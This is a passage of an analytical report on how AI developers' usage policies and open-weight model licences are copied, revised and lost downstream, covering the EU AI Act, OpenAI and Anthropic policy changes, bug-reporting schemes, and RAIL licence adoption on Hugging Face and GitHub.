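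| Social scoring | Bans scores that lead to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment | Bans evaluating people by "social behavior, personal traits, or biometric data", whatever the consequence |
| Identifying people in public by face or other biometrics | Bans real-time remote identification for law enforcement, with exceptions | Bans real-time remote identification by anyone, with no stated exceptions |

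The timing also fits, since OpenAI's changelog for 29 January 2025 records an update to "clarify prohibitions under applicable laws" four days before Article 5 of the EU AI Act began to apply. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements* lists the banned practices for customers and connects them to the company's usage policies.

The Act didn't require OpenAI to put these bans in its policy. Article 5 binds companies in Europe whether or not their supplier repeats it. Adding the bans gave OpenAI a contractual reason to cut off customers who break them. It also extended the bans to customers outside Europe, so a Texan employer with no European business may not use ChatGPT to read its workers' emotions.

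OpenAI also left out several of the Act's conditions, which makes some of its rules much broader than the Act's. Davidson and colleagues point out that social scientists often try to infer personality or attitudes from what people post online. The Act's ban on social scoring wouldn't cover that unless the score led to bad treatment, but OpenAI's rule appears to. The policy covers more misuse than before, but researchers now have to guess whether OpenAI means to ban their work.

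DataRobot, which sells AI software, handles the same article differently. Its *AI Policy* cites Article 5 and bans everything in it, then restates the main items in simpler words, such as "predicting a human being's risk of committing a crime". The citation covers anything the summary leaves out, so DataRobot is less likely to change the rule by shortening it.

### Wording from Chinese law

In Klyman's study, DeepSeek and the Chinese search company Baidu had very similar policies. Both barred users from "subverting state power", "overthrowing the socialist system" and damaging "the honor and interests of the state". Klyman traces these phrases to China's February 2024 guidance, the Basic Safety Requirements for generative AI. But Chinese regulations on internet services had used several of them since 2000, so the companies may have taken them from older website terms. In either case, the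 wording originated with the state, so the similarity is not evidence that the two companies copied from each other.

The third Chinese developer in the sample, 01.ai, had only a general ban on harming national security among its 11 prohibited uses. Its list was in a model licence, while Baidu's and DeepSeek's were in the terms for their online services. That may explain the difference, since the guidance is aimed at services, but three companies are too few to tell.

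### Copying or the same law?

When two policies share wording with a law, their differences are better evidence of where the wording came from than their similarities. Like the EU AI Act, Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict inferring emotions except for medical or safety reasons. According to Davidson and colleagues, Anthropic's rule uses the Act's phrase "of a natural person" and applies everywhere, while OpenAI's refers to "an individual's emotions" but keeps the Act's limit to workplaces and education. Each rule contains something from the Act that the other lacks, so neither company can have relied only on the other's text, and both most likely worked from the law.

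Another example is Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*, which, in a version from July 2024 or earlier, bans "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that distort someone's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. Anthropic has a similar rule against "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques". Nearly all of this language appears in Article 5, including the word "purposefully", which Microsoft kept and Anthropic didn't. The similarity between the two policies therefore doesn't necessarily mean that one company borrowed from the other.

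It is harder to tell how rules on professional advice spread. OpenAI prohibits tools that give people tailored advice that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Anthropic requires human oversight for uses such as law and healthcare. The law firm Baker Donelson observes in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* that both companies' rules align closely with new state laws in Illinois, Nevada and Utah that restrict AI therapy. Those laws can't be the original source, because Klyman had already found restrictions on medical, legal and financial advice at both companies in April 2024. They may have influenced the later wording, and the companies may also have watched each other or the same lawsuits over chatbots used for emotional support.

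Companies can also revise their policies at about the same time without copying each other. Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps because of similar worries, both changed their rules on access to their models in November 2026, eight days apart. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reported that Anthropic clarified which people and businesses its regional restrictions cover, while OpenAI began to require approval for services that give third parties direct access.

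### Duties to disclose

Companies can copy each other's usage policies only if they can see them. Most policies were public before any law required it, partly because the companies had encouraged each other to publish. In 2022, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs issued a set of best practices, quoted by Klyman, in which they told developers to publish usage guidelines prohibiting material harm "such as through spam, fraud, or astroturfing" (fake grassroots campaigns). In 2023, leading American companies promised the White House they would report "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use".

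Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to include their acceptable use policies in the documentation they keep for the EU's AI Office and give to companies that build on the model. It doesn't require them to publish the policies. California's 2025 law on frontier AI (the most capable models) goes further by requiring developers to publish any "generally applicable" restrictions on use when they release a new model. That wording doesn't cover exceptions negotiated with a single customer.

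A company can comply with either law by disclosing a short list or a copied one, but published policies do help companies notice when they lack a rule their competitors have. Choosing a rule that others already use also has a practical advantage. According to Klyman, developers have little data for building filters against rarely prohibited uses, and little reason to train their models to refuse them. A developer that bans something unusual may have to build its own safeguards, while one that bans malware or hate speech can use other people's work. This is a network benefit of the kind Kahan and Klausner described, and it favours rules against familiar dangers over rules against new ones.

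## What prompts AI companies to revise their usage policies?

Anthropic and OpenAI have each revised their usage policies roughly once a year since 2023, while software licences in the 2000s had about a 7% chance of changing in a given year. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) lists five versions of Anthropic's policy, and OpenAI's changelog has 14 entries going back to February 2021.

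| Date | Company | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February 2023 | OpenAI | Merged its content rules with its rules for particular uses |
| 15 September 2023 | Anthropic | Earliest version in its listed history |
| 10 January 2024 | OpenAI | Rewrote the rules and dropped the ban on "military and warfare" |
| 6 June 2024 | Anthropic | Set 12 sections of prohibitions and seven high-risk categories |
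| 26 June 2024 | Anthropic | Replaced the previous version after 20 days |
| 29 January 2025 | OpenAI | Added bans that match the EU AI Act |
| 15 September 2025 | Anthropic | Added a section on hacking and narrowed the political rules |
| 29 October 2025 | OpenAI | Applied one set of rules to all its products |
| 12 November 2026 | Anthropic | Rebuilt the high-risk rules and added rules for hardware |
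| 20 November 2026 | OpenAI | Restricted intermediaries and the training of rival models |

Neither company went more than 15 months without a new version. A gap of more than two years would have refuted the prediction of frequent change. The prediction also held that large companies revise more than small ones, which has less support. OpenAI made nine of its 14 revisions in 2021 and 2022, when it was much smaller, though many of those were minor, such as a note on tools that write tweets.

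### The deletion of "military and warfare"

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's policy explicitly banned military uses. The revised policy prohibited users from harming themselves or others and gave weapons development as an example. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) revealed the change two days later. OpenAI's changelog says the revision was meant "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance" and does not mention the military.

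A spokesperson told The Intercept that OpenAI wanted universal principles that were easy to remember. But the new wording was less clear than the old about military use in general. The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* reported that the spokesperson wouldn't say whether the ban on harming others ruled it out.

Palazzolo, in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, suggested that the narrower rule could open the lucrative defence market to OpenAI. Later versions of the policy fit this explanation. By October 2025 it allowed national security work with OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI expresses support for some of that work in the 2026 text. These changes don't prove the motive, because OpenAI rewrote the whole document in January 2024 and the old ban also covered harmless work, such as a military hospital's paperwork. The episode does show that a company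 can call a revision a clarification even when it also removes a major prohibition.

### Anthropic's 2026 revision

Anthropic also describes most of its 2026 changes as clarifications. *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that even a clarification matters to companies that build on Claude, because a customer or the company's own legal department can now point to the explicit text. Some of the changes do more than clarify. The table below draws on Rijo's comparison with the 2025 text and on *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026).

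| Subject | Change | Direction | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive campaigns | A new section gathers rules from four others and names websites built to sway search engines and AI answers | Clearer, and tighter on search and AI answers | It had seen state media, propaganda offices and companies use Claude this way |
| Political targeting | The ban on personalised vote or campaign targeting is gone | Looser | It refines its political rules in each version |
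| Weapons and surveillance | More explicit rules, including on weapons software | Tighter | New patterns of misuse over the past year |
| High-risk advice and decisions | Eleven named areas replace seven broad categories | Clearer, in places tighter | To clarify its requirements in areas like health and finance |
| Automated publishing | No longer on the high-risk list | Looser | Not in the announcement's opening summary |
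| Hardware | New controls for six kinds of physical action | Tighter | Claude now does longer and more independent work |
| Enforcement | Anthropic can act when it suspects a violation, not only when it learns of one | Tighter, with warnings as a milder option | Not in the announcement's opening summary |
| Cruelty to Claude | A new ban on "sustained and needless" abuse | Tighter | To address extreme cases with no discernible purpose |

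The new section on deceptive campaigns raises the number of sections of universal prohibitions from 14 to 15. Anthropic says it already banned the fake accounts and fabricated news sites that it found, so the old text covered that activity. The new section is an improvement because customers no longer have to piece the rule together from the sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation.

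Anthropic has loosened its political rules twice. The June 2024 version banned all campaigning and lobbying, including help with an honest leaflet for a local candidate. The 2025 version banned only deceptive or disruptive uses and the targeting of voters, and the 2026 version dropped the targeting rule. A campaign may now use Claude to write a different truthful message for each voter, provided it follows the rules on privacy and deception. Goa lists election targeting among the rules that Anthropic tightened. This is hard to reconcile with the deletion Rijo found, although the rules on impersonating candidates and election officials are now more detailed. The targeting ban was still in force for the American midterm elections on 3 November, nine days before the 2026 version took effect.

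Removing automated publishing from the high-risk list also gives customers more freedom. A website that automatically published news articles generated with Claude used to need a qualified reviewer and had to disclose the use of AI. Neither requirement now applies to news as such. The rules on disinformation and fake media still apply to propagandists, but a careless publisher who means no harm can skip the review.

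The other high-risk rules mostly became more precise. In June 2024, a single "employment and housing" category focused on hiring and eligibility. Anthropic's current text separates the two and extends the employment rules to setting shifts and pay, evaluating workers and dismissing them. It also adds rules on public benefits, access to healthcare and immigration status. In all 11 areas, a qualified person must review a recommendation before anyone relies on it, and the person affected must be told that AI produced it.

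Customers also get some new exceptions. An insurer, for example, can use Claude to pay a claim in full without human review, but needs a reviewer if Claude recommends refusing it or paying only part. The exception saves work where a mistake is unlikely to hurt the claimant, though the insurer might pay fraudulent claims.

One change in Anthropic's 2026 rules seems to reverse a loosening from the year before. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) limited the high-risk rules to output that consumers see and excluded dealings between businesses, so an employer who used Claude internally to rank job applicants could have argued that the rules didn't apply. The 2026 rules apply to anyone who uses Claude for a recommendation in a listed area, including ranking job candidates.

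The hardware rules have no counterpart in the June 2024 text. They cover machines that act on Claude's output without human approval and could move through shared spaces, injure someone by force, release hazardous energy or materials, act on the human body, control safety systems or run industrial processes. Few other rules in either company's policy are as specific about what a customer must build. For a warehouse robot, a qualified person must be able to watch and stop it at any time. The robot must also stop or hold a safe position if it loses its connection to Anthropic, and something other than the model must enforce its limits on speed and force.

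The change from "learn" to "suspect" in the enforcement paragraph makes every other rule easier to enforce, because Anthropic no longer needs to establish a violation before it suspends someone. An innocent customer can therefore lose access over something that only looks like misuse. The change favours the company, although the option to warn customers first may make some of its responses milder.

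### OpenAI's 2026 revision

OpenAI changed fewer rules and kept parts of its October 2025 text almost word for word. The ban on political campaigning, for example, is the same.

| Subject | Change since October 2025 | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes automation | Covers actions such as transactions and submissions as well as decisions | Tighter |
| Law enforcement | Requires OpenAI's approval, as national security work already did | Tighter |
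| Licensed advice | Applies to building or offering tools that advise others, and bars claims that the AI holds credentials | Looser for private users, tighter for AI products |
| Children and teens | Separates sexual abuse from other risks and names sextortion | Clearer |
| Training other models | Gives a detailed list of banned ways to use outputs | Clearer, according to OpenAI |
| Intermediaries | Requires approval to give third parties direct access to models | Tighter |
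| Exceptions | Lets OpenAI exempt particular partners from some restrictions | Looser |

Research on standard terms predicts company-friendly changes like OpenAI's power to make exceptions. OpenAI's *We're updating our Usage Policies* mentions the approval rules for national security and law enforcement, but neither it nor the changelog mentions the broader power. OpenAI does say it considers the partner's safeguards, so the exceptions could be stricter in practice than they look.

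The wording of OpenAI's rule against training models on its outputs fits a wish to stop competitors better than it fits the safety reason OpenAI gives, which is that someone could copy its models' capabilities without copying their safeguards. That risk is real, but the rule covers only models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for" OpenAI's own. It probably wouldn't cover a dangerous specialised model that doesn't compete with OpenAI's products, even though that model would carry the same risk.

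The rule on intermediaries also has a safety reason and a commercial one. It covers model routers and gateways, which sell direct access to models from several developers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reported that approved services must match OpenAI's protections, investigate suspected misuse and coordinate enforcement. OpenAI says it wants consistent safeguards wherever people access its models.

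Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, emphasises commercial factors. Some intermediaries buy access through pools of cheap accounts and sell it for as little as 5% to 30% of OpenAI's price. In an audit Huxiu cites, nearly 46% of tests to identify the model behind such services failed, so buyers may not get the model they pay for. Huxiu suggests that OpenAI chose to approve intermediaries instead of banning them partly because they reach customers it can't easily serve and can help it spot people who copy its models.

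OpenAI required its early customers to register their applications, but dropped that requirement in November 2022 and turned to automated and manual monitoring. Under the 2026 rule, it again requires approval for the services where it has the most trouble seeing who is using the model.

### What triggers a revision?

The reasons both companies give fall into five groups: misuse they have observed, new capabilities, new products, law, and customer demand. The first three tend to come with tighter rules, and customer demand with looser ones.

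Observed misuse is the best-documented trigger at Anthropic. When the company announced its new section on hacking in August 2025, it cited its first threat report, published earlier that year. In 2026 it published another threat report in September and announced the rules on deceptive campaigns in October. Anthropic also cited new capabilities in both policy announcements, so it is hard to tell whether misuse or capabilities mattered more. The 2025 revision was also partly a response to new products, since Anthropic pointed to its new tools Claude Code and Computer Use. OpenAI's changelog has a simpler example of a product trigger, an August 2021 entry that added information on code generation.

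Anthropic's rules on weapons have changed more than its rules on everyday misuse such as scams, which suggests that companies don't learn only from the misuse they see most often. Its June 2024 policy had one item on weapons, which didn't name biological or chemical ones. The current policy has six. Over the same period, the section on fraud went from 11 items to nine, partly because Anthropic moved some of its content to a new section on deceptive campaigns. The number of items is a crude measure, but the weapons rule clearly hasn't become a "black hole" that nobody revisits. Anthropic says it observed weapons-related misuse last year, so companies that host models may also see more of this danger than the research on software sellers suggests.

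A law can influence usage policies before it takes effect, and it doesn't always make them stricter. Anthropic's June 2024 policy banned sorting people by biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership and other traits. The list matches Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which began to apply almost eight months later. The same policy banned emotion recognition without exception, while the current version allows it for medical or safety reasons, as the Act does. Anthropic listed "regulatory developments" among its reasons for the 2025 update. If the Act prompted the exception, it led Anthropic to relax its own rule. That change may be sensible, since a system that detects drowsy drivers could save lives.

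Anthropic first loosened its political rules at customers' request, saying in 2025 that users had found the blanket ban an obstacle to policy research, civic education and political writing. Demand may also explain why the policy no longer names payday loans or multi-level marketing. A payday lender can now use Claude if its practices aren't predatory or deceptive, and Anthropic has added a statement that it doesn't categorically exclude any industry. These deletions are some evidence that the company reviews old rules as well as adding new ones.

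This account relies heavily on what the companies choose to disclose. A company has more reason to announce that it tightened a rule after finding propagandists than to announce that a rule was costing it sales. Customer demand and competition therefore probably matter more than the public explanations suggest. The United States government's demands on Anthropic over military use are a separate test of how far a buyer can force a company to change its policy.

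### How privacy policies and bug-reporting rules changed

*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines how a related kind of document, the privacy policy, changes over time. The researchers collected 74 versions of privacy policies and 115 supplementary documents from 11 AI companies in five countries, up to August 2025. A program matched the sentences in consecutive versions and found 3,463 edits, most of them additions. Two of the researchers then sorted the edits by subject.

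The researchers then compared the edits with a timeline of events and concluded that product releases and regulation were the main drivers. Companies often updated their policies alongside a launch but took longer to respond to regulators. The method can't firmly establish causes, because AI companies launch products so often that many edits will follow a launch by chance. The delay after regulatory action makes sense, though, since a company may have to negotiate with the regulator before it knows what to write.

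Privacy policies also changed more often than usage policies. Tao and colleagues found 22 versions of OpenAI's privacy policy between February 2021 and June 2025, while OpenAI's changelog lists 12 revisions of its usage policy in the same period. Anthropic had 13 versions of its privacy policy between February 2023 and May 2025 but only three of its usage policy. The true difference is somewhat smaller, because the researchers counted even archived versions with small edits, which a changelog may omit.

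One explanation is that a bad privacy policy can cost the company money. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million, partly because it hadn't told users enough about how it processed their data. No regulator checks in the same way whether a usage policy bans the right things. Another explanation is that the two documents serve different purposes. A new product that collects voice recordings requires a new description in the privacy policy, whereas an existing ban on fraud already covers voice fraud without an edit.

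Vulnerability reporting policies set out which security flaws outside researchers may report and whether they will be paid. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no reporting channel and only 18% explicitly addressed AI risks. The study also tracked 48 companies that did address AI risks and recorded 205 changes to their AI rules.

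Piao and colleagues compared these policies with 320 incidents and 260 academic articles, and concluded that companies may address AI flaws after researchers have studied them or incidents have revealed them. Among policies that took a position, about 90% accepted reports of model extraction, in which someone copies a model through its answers. Only 45% accepted reports of harmful output, although most of the public incidents concerned harmful content, and 27% accepted reports of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

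Excluding jailbreaks and harmful outputs from bug-reporting schemes looks like the pattern in usage policies, where developers protect their own business more consistently than they protect outsiders. However, a jailbreak is harder to fix than an ordinary software bug, and a company might not want to pay a reward for each of thousands of similar prompts. Some companies also accept these reports through other channels, such as Anthropic's email address for harmful outputs.

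### Changes outside the policy

A company can respond to a new danger without editing its policy. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that broke its usage policies between February 2024 and October 2025. During that time, it revised the policy only once, to clarify prohibitions under existing laws. Its general bans on fraud and deception were apparently enough, and the hard part was finding the offenders.

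On 30 October 2026, nine days after publishing its new policy, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give teenagers narrower answers about weapons and security systems, even in chats that seem harmless. It also planned to limit reconstructions of past mass attacks for all users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026). Someone who compared only versions of the usage policy would miss these substantial changes to what people can do with the product.

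Companies sometimes add a rule to their usage policy after building the safeguard that enforces it. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end abusive conversations in August 2025, but didn't ban the abuse until November 2026. In the 15 months between, the models could end a conversation over conduct that the policy didn't mention. Goa reports that the company will enforce the ban with the same tool.

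In cybersecurity and the life sciences, much of what users can do in practice now depends on decisions made outside the usage policy. Anthropic's policy permits security research on a system with its owner's authorisation, but the company's classifiers may still block that work. A researcher can then apply to the Cyber Verification Program for adjusted safeguards. Legitimate researchers' access therefore depends on how Anthropic tunes the classifiers and whom it admits to the programme, and it can change either without issuing a new policy. This arrangement handles dual-use research better than a longer list of bans could, since the same request may come from a defender or an attacker. But it is harder for outsiders to check, because the policy mentions that such programmes have eligibility criteria but does not list them.

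Contract wording matters most where the developer's own safeguards don't reach. According to Huxiu, OpenAI describes two layers of protection for its models. Refusals trained into a model work wherever people use it. Monitoring, investigations and account bans depend on systems around the model, and an intermediary can defeat them by hiding its customers' identities. OpenAI can't run those checks on someone else's platform, so it needs a contract that requires the intermediary to run them. Anthropic's hardware rules address a similar gap, because its classifiers can screen a command to a robot arm but can't detect whether a person is standing next to the arm.

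## What happens to use restrictions after model weights are released?

After releasing a model's weights, a developer can rely only on the model's training and the licence. A licence restriction can stop protecting people for several reasons, only some of which the developer controls.

| Outcome | What happens | Example | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen text | The restriction still applies, but in the words of the release date | A 2024 licence with no clause on physical injury | The developer, for later models only |
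| Lost text | Someone shares the model without passing on the restriction | An adapted version of Google's Gemma labelled Apache 2.0 | Whoever shares it, or the website that hosts it |
| Abandonment | The developer leaves the restriction out of its next model | Gemma 4 | The developer |

### How Responsible AI Licences spread

Researchers proposed licences with behavioural-use clauses in 2018. Common open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT allow any use, and many research teams couldn't afford a custom licence. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption for Responsible* that these teams often had to choose between releasing a model without restrictions and not releasing it.

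BigScience released BLOOM in 2022 under a RAIL that forbids, among other things, breaking the law, spreading verifiably false information and predicting whether someone will commit a crime. The image generator Stable Diffusion came out under another RAIL the same year. Meta wrote its own licence for Llama 2 in 2023, with similar restrictions.

The flow-down duty works like copyleft, a rule in some open-source licences that anyone who shares modified software must keep the same licence. Suppose a university releases a model under an OpenRAIL, the kind of RAIL that allows commercial use. A startup trains the model further to answer medical questions, and a clinic downloads the result. The startup can charge for its version, but it must pass the university's use restrictions on to the clinic. If it doesn't, it breaches the licence, and the clinic may never learn about them. The arrangement also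 assumes that copyright protects model weights, which is uncertain.

McDuff and colleagues interviewed four people who had released projects under these licences. One said that licensing was "not our expertise". Another chose not to modify an open-source licence because users would struggle to tell the two versions apart. A roboticist wanted a ban on harming people and property, which existing licences lacked. The sample is very small, but the answers match what contract research would predict, since most of these reasons favour reusing a known text and only the roboticist's favours writing a new one.

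### A smaller share of many more models

Most of the adoption figures come from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. In September 2022, 209 of its model repositories had a RAIL, about 1% of those with any licence. By January 2024, the number was 41,700 out of 174,163, or 24%. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow et al., 2025) reported a share of 12.1% in May 2025, compared with 61.5% for open-source licences.

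The 2025 study covered 1.7 million repositories, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. Both of its percentages must be shares of the licensed repositories, because 61.5% of all 1.7 million would be over a million, more than had any licence. They are therefore comparable with the earlier 24%, which was also a share of licensed repositories. On that basis, about 79,000 repositories had a RAIL in 2025, so the number nearly doubled while the share fell by half.

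The two studies may not have counted the same licences, though. The 2024 figure left out 3,566 repositories under Llama 2's licence, and including them would have raised the share to 26%. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that 19% of licensed models had licences written specifically for AI in April 2025. That category probably includes Llama's and Gemma's licences, and if so, the share fell by about a quarter rather than a half. McDuff and colleagues describe adoption as increasing, which is true of the number of models but not of the share.

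The share of models with RAILs could have declined without developers changing their minds about restrictions. In January 2024, image generators were the most common type of model with a RAIL, because so many people had adapted Stable Diffusion and kept its licence. The early boom therefore came partly from that licence's flow-down duty, which required adapted models to keep its restrictions. If people later built more on models with open-source licences, such as Mistral's or Alibaba's Qwen, that alone would have lowered the share. The repository count also overstated how much RAILs mattered, since they ranked only fourth by downloads in January 2024.

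### What a menu of clauses does

McDuff and colleagues worried that too many slightly different licences would confuse users, so they built a website that generates licences. Someone making a licence chooses whether it is for a model, source code or an application, and whether it allows research only, proprietary use or open use. The website inserts 10 mandatory clauses and offers 15 optional ones. Between March 2024 and May 2025, people used it to make 308 licences, not counting obvious tests, and about half of them customised the clauses.

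The other half apparently kept the standard ten. Defaults strongly affect people's choices elsewhere, so many of these users would probably have accepted a different ten. The generator gave everyone the same mandatory clauses, so its records can't show what users would have written on their own.

The ten mandatory clauses came from an analysis of earlier RAILs, so the menu passes on earlier drafters' priorities to people who may never have thought about them. This gives a small research team a fairly complete list for familiar dangers without having to draft it, but is less useful for new dangers that earlier drafters didn't consider.

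Clauses about death and bodily harm were the least popular. McDuff and colleagues suggest that users found it hard to imagine a text generator injuring anyone, and they expect such clauses to matter more as AI spreads into robots. A developer who left out the bodily-harm clause in 2024 can't add it to copies people have already downloaded, whereas Anthropic could add its hardware rules to the policy for its hosted models in 2026.

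The generator improves on copying from old files because it records which version of the template each licence came from and lets its maintainers correct the template once for all later users. McDuff and colleagues acknowledge that the list may already need some revision.

They also measured how much wording existing licences share, by counting the two-word sequences that each pair of licences has in common. Most licences overlapped by at least 10% with some other licence, and a few were almost identical. Near-identical text is good evidence of copying, but a 10% overlap is weak evidence because any two legal documents share phrases like "of the".

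The measure can also miss rules that are similar in substance. BigScience's licence forbids using the model to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". Under Llama's policy, users may not "engage in, promote, incite, or facilitate the harassment, abuse, threatening, or bullying" of people. McDuff and colleagues cite these as similar restrictions, yet the passages share no two-word sequence. The drafters may have had the same concern without copying each other.

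### Restrictions that disappear along the way

People often fine-tune a released model, which means training it further for a particular purpose, and then share the result. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) compared the licence labels of fine-tuned models on Hugging Face with those of the models they were made from. The labels differed in about 48,000 of 320,065 pairs (14.98%).

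Laufer and colleagues ranked the 20 most common licences so that as many of these changes as possible ran from higher to lower on the list, and about 84% did. Gemma's licence came first, followed by two versions of Llama's and two OpenRAILs. Models derived from Gemma most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT, even though Gemma's licence required anyone who shared a modified version to include a copy of the agreement.

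The drift wasn't entirely towards fewer restrictions. A generic OpenRAIL label ranked 16th, below Apache 2.0, which suggests more people switched to it than away from it. Several copyleft licences also ranked near the bottom.

The 15% figure doesn't measure how often use restrictions disappear, because many of the parents never had any. Suppose a fifth of the parents had them. If labels changed equally often for all parents, 15% of the restricted ones would have a child with a different label. If every change came from a restricted parent, 75% of them would. The figure therefore doesn't show whether the prediction that most adapted models lose their behavioural-use clauses is right. The study also relies on the labels uploaders report, and someone who changes the label may still include the old terms in a file.

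Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal enforcement. Many uploaders may also have let a tool fill in the model's documentation without thinking about the licence, much as the lawyers in Nyarko's study left out a clause because their template didn't have it. Laufer and colleagues' data fit this explanation too. A fine-tuned model's documentation is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivative models have documentation that contains a phrase such as "automatically generated".

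Jewitt and colleagues looked at the next step, when a programmer builds an application on a model. They searched GitHub, a website for sharing code, for Python files that mentioned any of 9,112 popular models. A program then checked that the code ran the model, and the researchers compared the model's licence with the application's. The licences conflicted in 128,568 of 362,424 cases, or 35.5%.

The paper describes the 35.5% as cases where restrictive clauses disappeared under permissive terms, but not all of these clauses restricted harmful uses. In 109,214 cases, about 30% of the total, the model had an AI-specific licence and the application had a permissive one. Most of the other conflicts involved bans on commercial use. Only 0.4% of applications built on models with AI-specific licences also had an AI-specific licence, while 25.3% of those built on copyleft models kept a copyleft licence.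 Programmers have known about copyleft for decades, which may explain some of the difference.

Not all of these conflicts are breaches. A programmer can publish MIT-licensed code that downloads Llama from Hugging Face, where Llama's own terms still apply. Jewitt and colleagues count this as a conflict because AI-specific licences commonly require applications to include the original terms. A lawyer could argue that code that only calls a model doesn't redistribute it. When the researchers used the European Commission's compatibility rules instead, the conflict rate fell to 3.2%, and under an earlier research project's rules it was 1.1%. Neither set of rules was designed for AI licences, so both probably miss real conflicts, but the range shows how much the result depends on one reading of the duty to pass on the original terms.

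People also fail to pass on the text of licences that restrict almost nothing. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined 4,077 models labelled with a permissive licence (MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD), which allows nearly any use but requires people to pass on the licence text and copyright notices. The full text was missing for 95.8% of the models. Among applications linked to models that had both the text and a notice, only 5.75% preserved the notice.

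The researchers call this permissive-washing, because the work is labelled as permissively licensed but lacks the document that grants the permission. We can't learn from the audit how many use restrictions disappeared, since these licences have none. But it makes carelessness a more likely cause of lost text than dislike of restrictions. Of the applications, which were on GitHub, 91.9% included the full text of their own licences. GitHub users normally put the licence in a separate file, while Hugging Face users mostly just name it in the model's description. Hugging Face could probably prevent many losses by copying the parent's licence file automatically.

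None of these studies measures how people use the models, and a fraudster can ignore a RAIL that is still attached, while a hospital may use a model that has lost its restrictions without causing harm. McDuff and colleagues point out that software can detect a RAIL model in someone's code but may not be able to determine whether the code uses it for a forbidden purpose.

### Developers who dropped their restrictions

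Some developers have removed use restrictions deliberately, but there is no general move in that direction.

| Models | Earlier terms | Later terms |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemma | Google's own licence, with prohibited uses | Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4 |
| DeepSeek | Use restrictions on V3 | MIT for R1 |
| Stable Diffusion | A RAIL | An open-source licence, then a RAIL again |
| Meta's Llama and Muse | Meta's own licence, with prohibited uses | A new Meta licence, also with prohibited uses |

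Google's April announcement, *Gemma 4* (2026), says that developers need autonomy, control and clarity, and that the Apache 2.0 licence spares them from "navigat[ing] prescriptive terms of service". It calls the licence "industry-standard" and its terms "well-understood", appealing to the learning and network benefits that Kahan and Klausner described. Google doesn't argue that the old restrictions had failed or that Gemma 4 is harder to misuse. The announcement also doesn't relicense earlier Gemma models, so the old prohibitions still apply to them but not to the newer, more capable model.

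DeepSeek's reasons are less clear. McDuff and colleagues think developers who switch licences are struggling with uncertainty, because nobody has standardised behavioural-use clauses or tested them in court. This is a plausible explanation for the DeepSeek and Stable Diffusion licence changes, but it is the researchers' interpretation rather than the developers' own account.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced in October that the model would come under a new Muse Model License with "limited commercial terms". Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, reports that users must accept an acceptable use policy, display "Built with Muse" on their products and get a separate licence if their company makes more than $20 million a month. These terms also apply to modified versions and to the model's outputs.

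Besides its safety restrictions, Llama 2's licence had a commercial limit for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. A company that wants large users to pay can't use Apache 2.0, because Apache lets them use the model for free. Meta therefore needs its own licence for commercial reasons, and adding safety restrictions to it takes little extra effort. Google charges nobody for Gemma 4, so the safety restrictions alone would have to justify an unfamiliar licence. This commercial difference may explain the two companies' choices better than any difference in how worried they are about misuse.

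Lambert expects that many people will ignore the Muse licence and that Meta will pursue only egregious violations. Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, a widely used kind of copy converted to run on ordinary computers, is still labelled with Meta's licence. Amazon has also written its own licence for its open-weight model Ergo, although a custom licence doesn't always restrict harmful uses.

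A developer can compensate for weak terms by making the model safer. Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because it was releasing the weights, and it recommends that people who deploy the model add their own safeguards. But people with the weights can undo some of the safety training by retraining the model.

### Should a licence restrict use at all?

Many open-source developers object to behavioural-use clauses, however well drafted. Free software gives people the freedom to run a program for any purpose, to study it, to share it and to share modified versions. A ban on particular uses violates the first freedom, even if nearly everyone agrees with the ban. The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, began work on a definition of open-source AI partly in response to the spread of RAILs.

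Use restrictions also face practical objections. A developer who combines several models may have to follow the strictest set of restrictions among them. Someone who uses code under the GPL, a common copyleft licence, may be unable to release the result under an OpenRAIL, because the GPL has its own requirements. Lambert adds that Meta's terms on outputs make it unclear whether people can safely use Muse to generate training data for other models.

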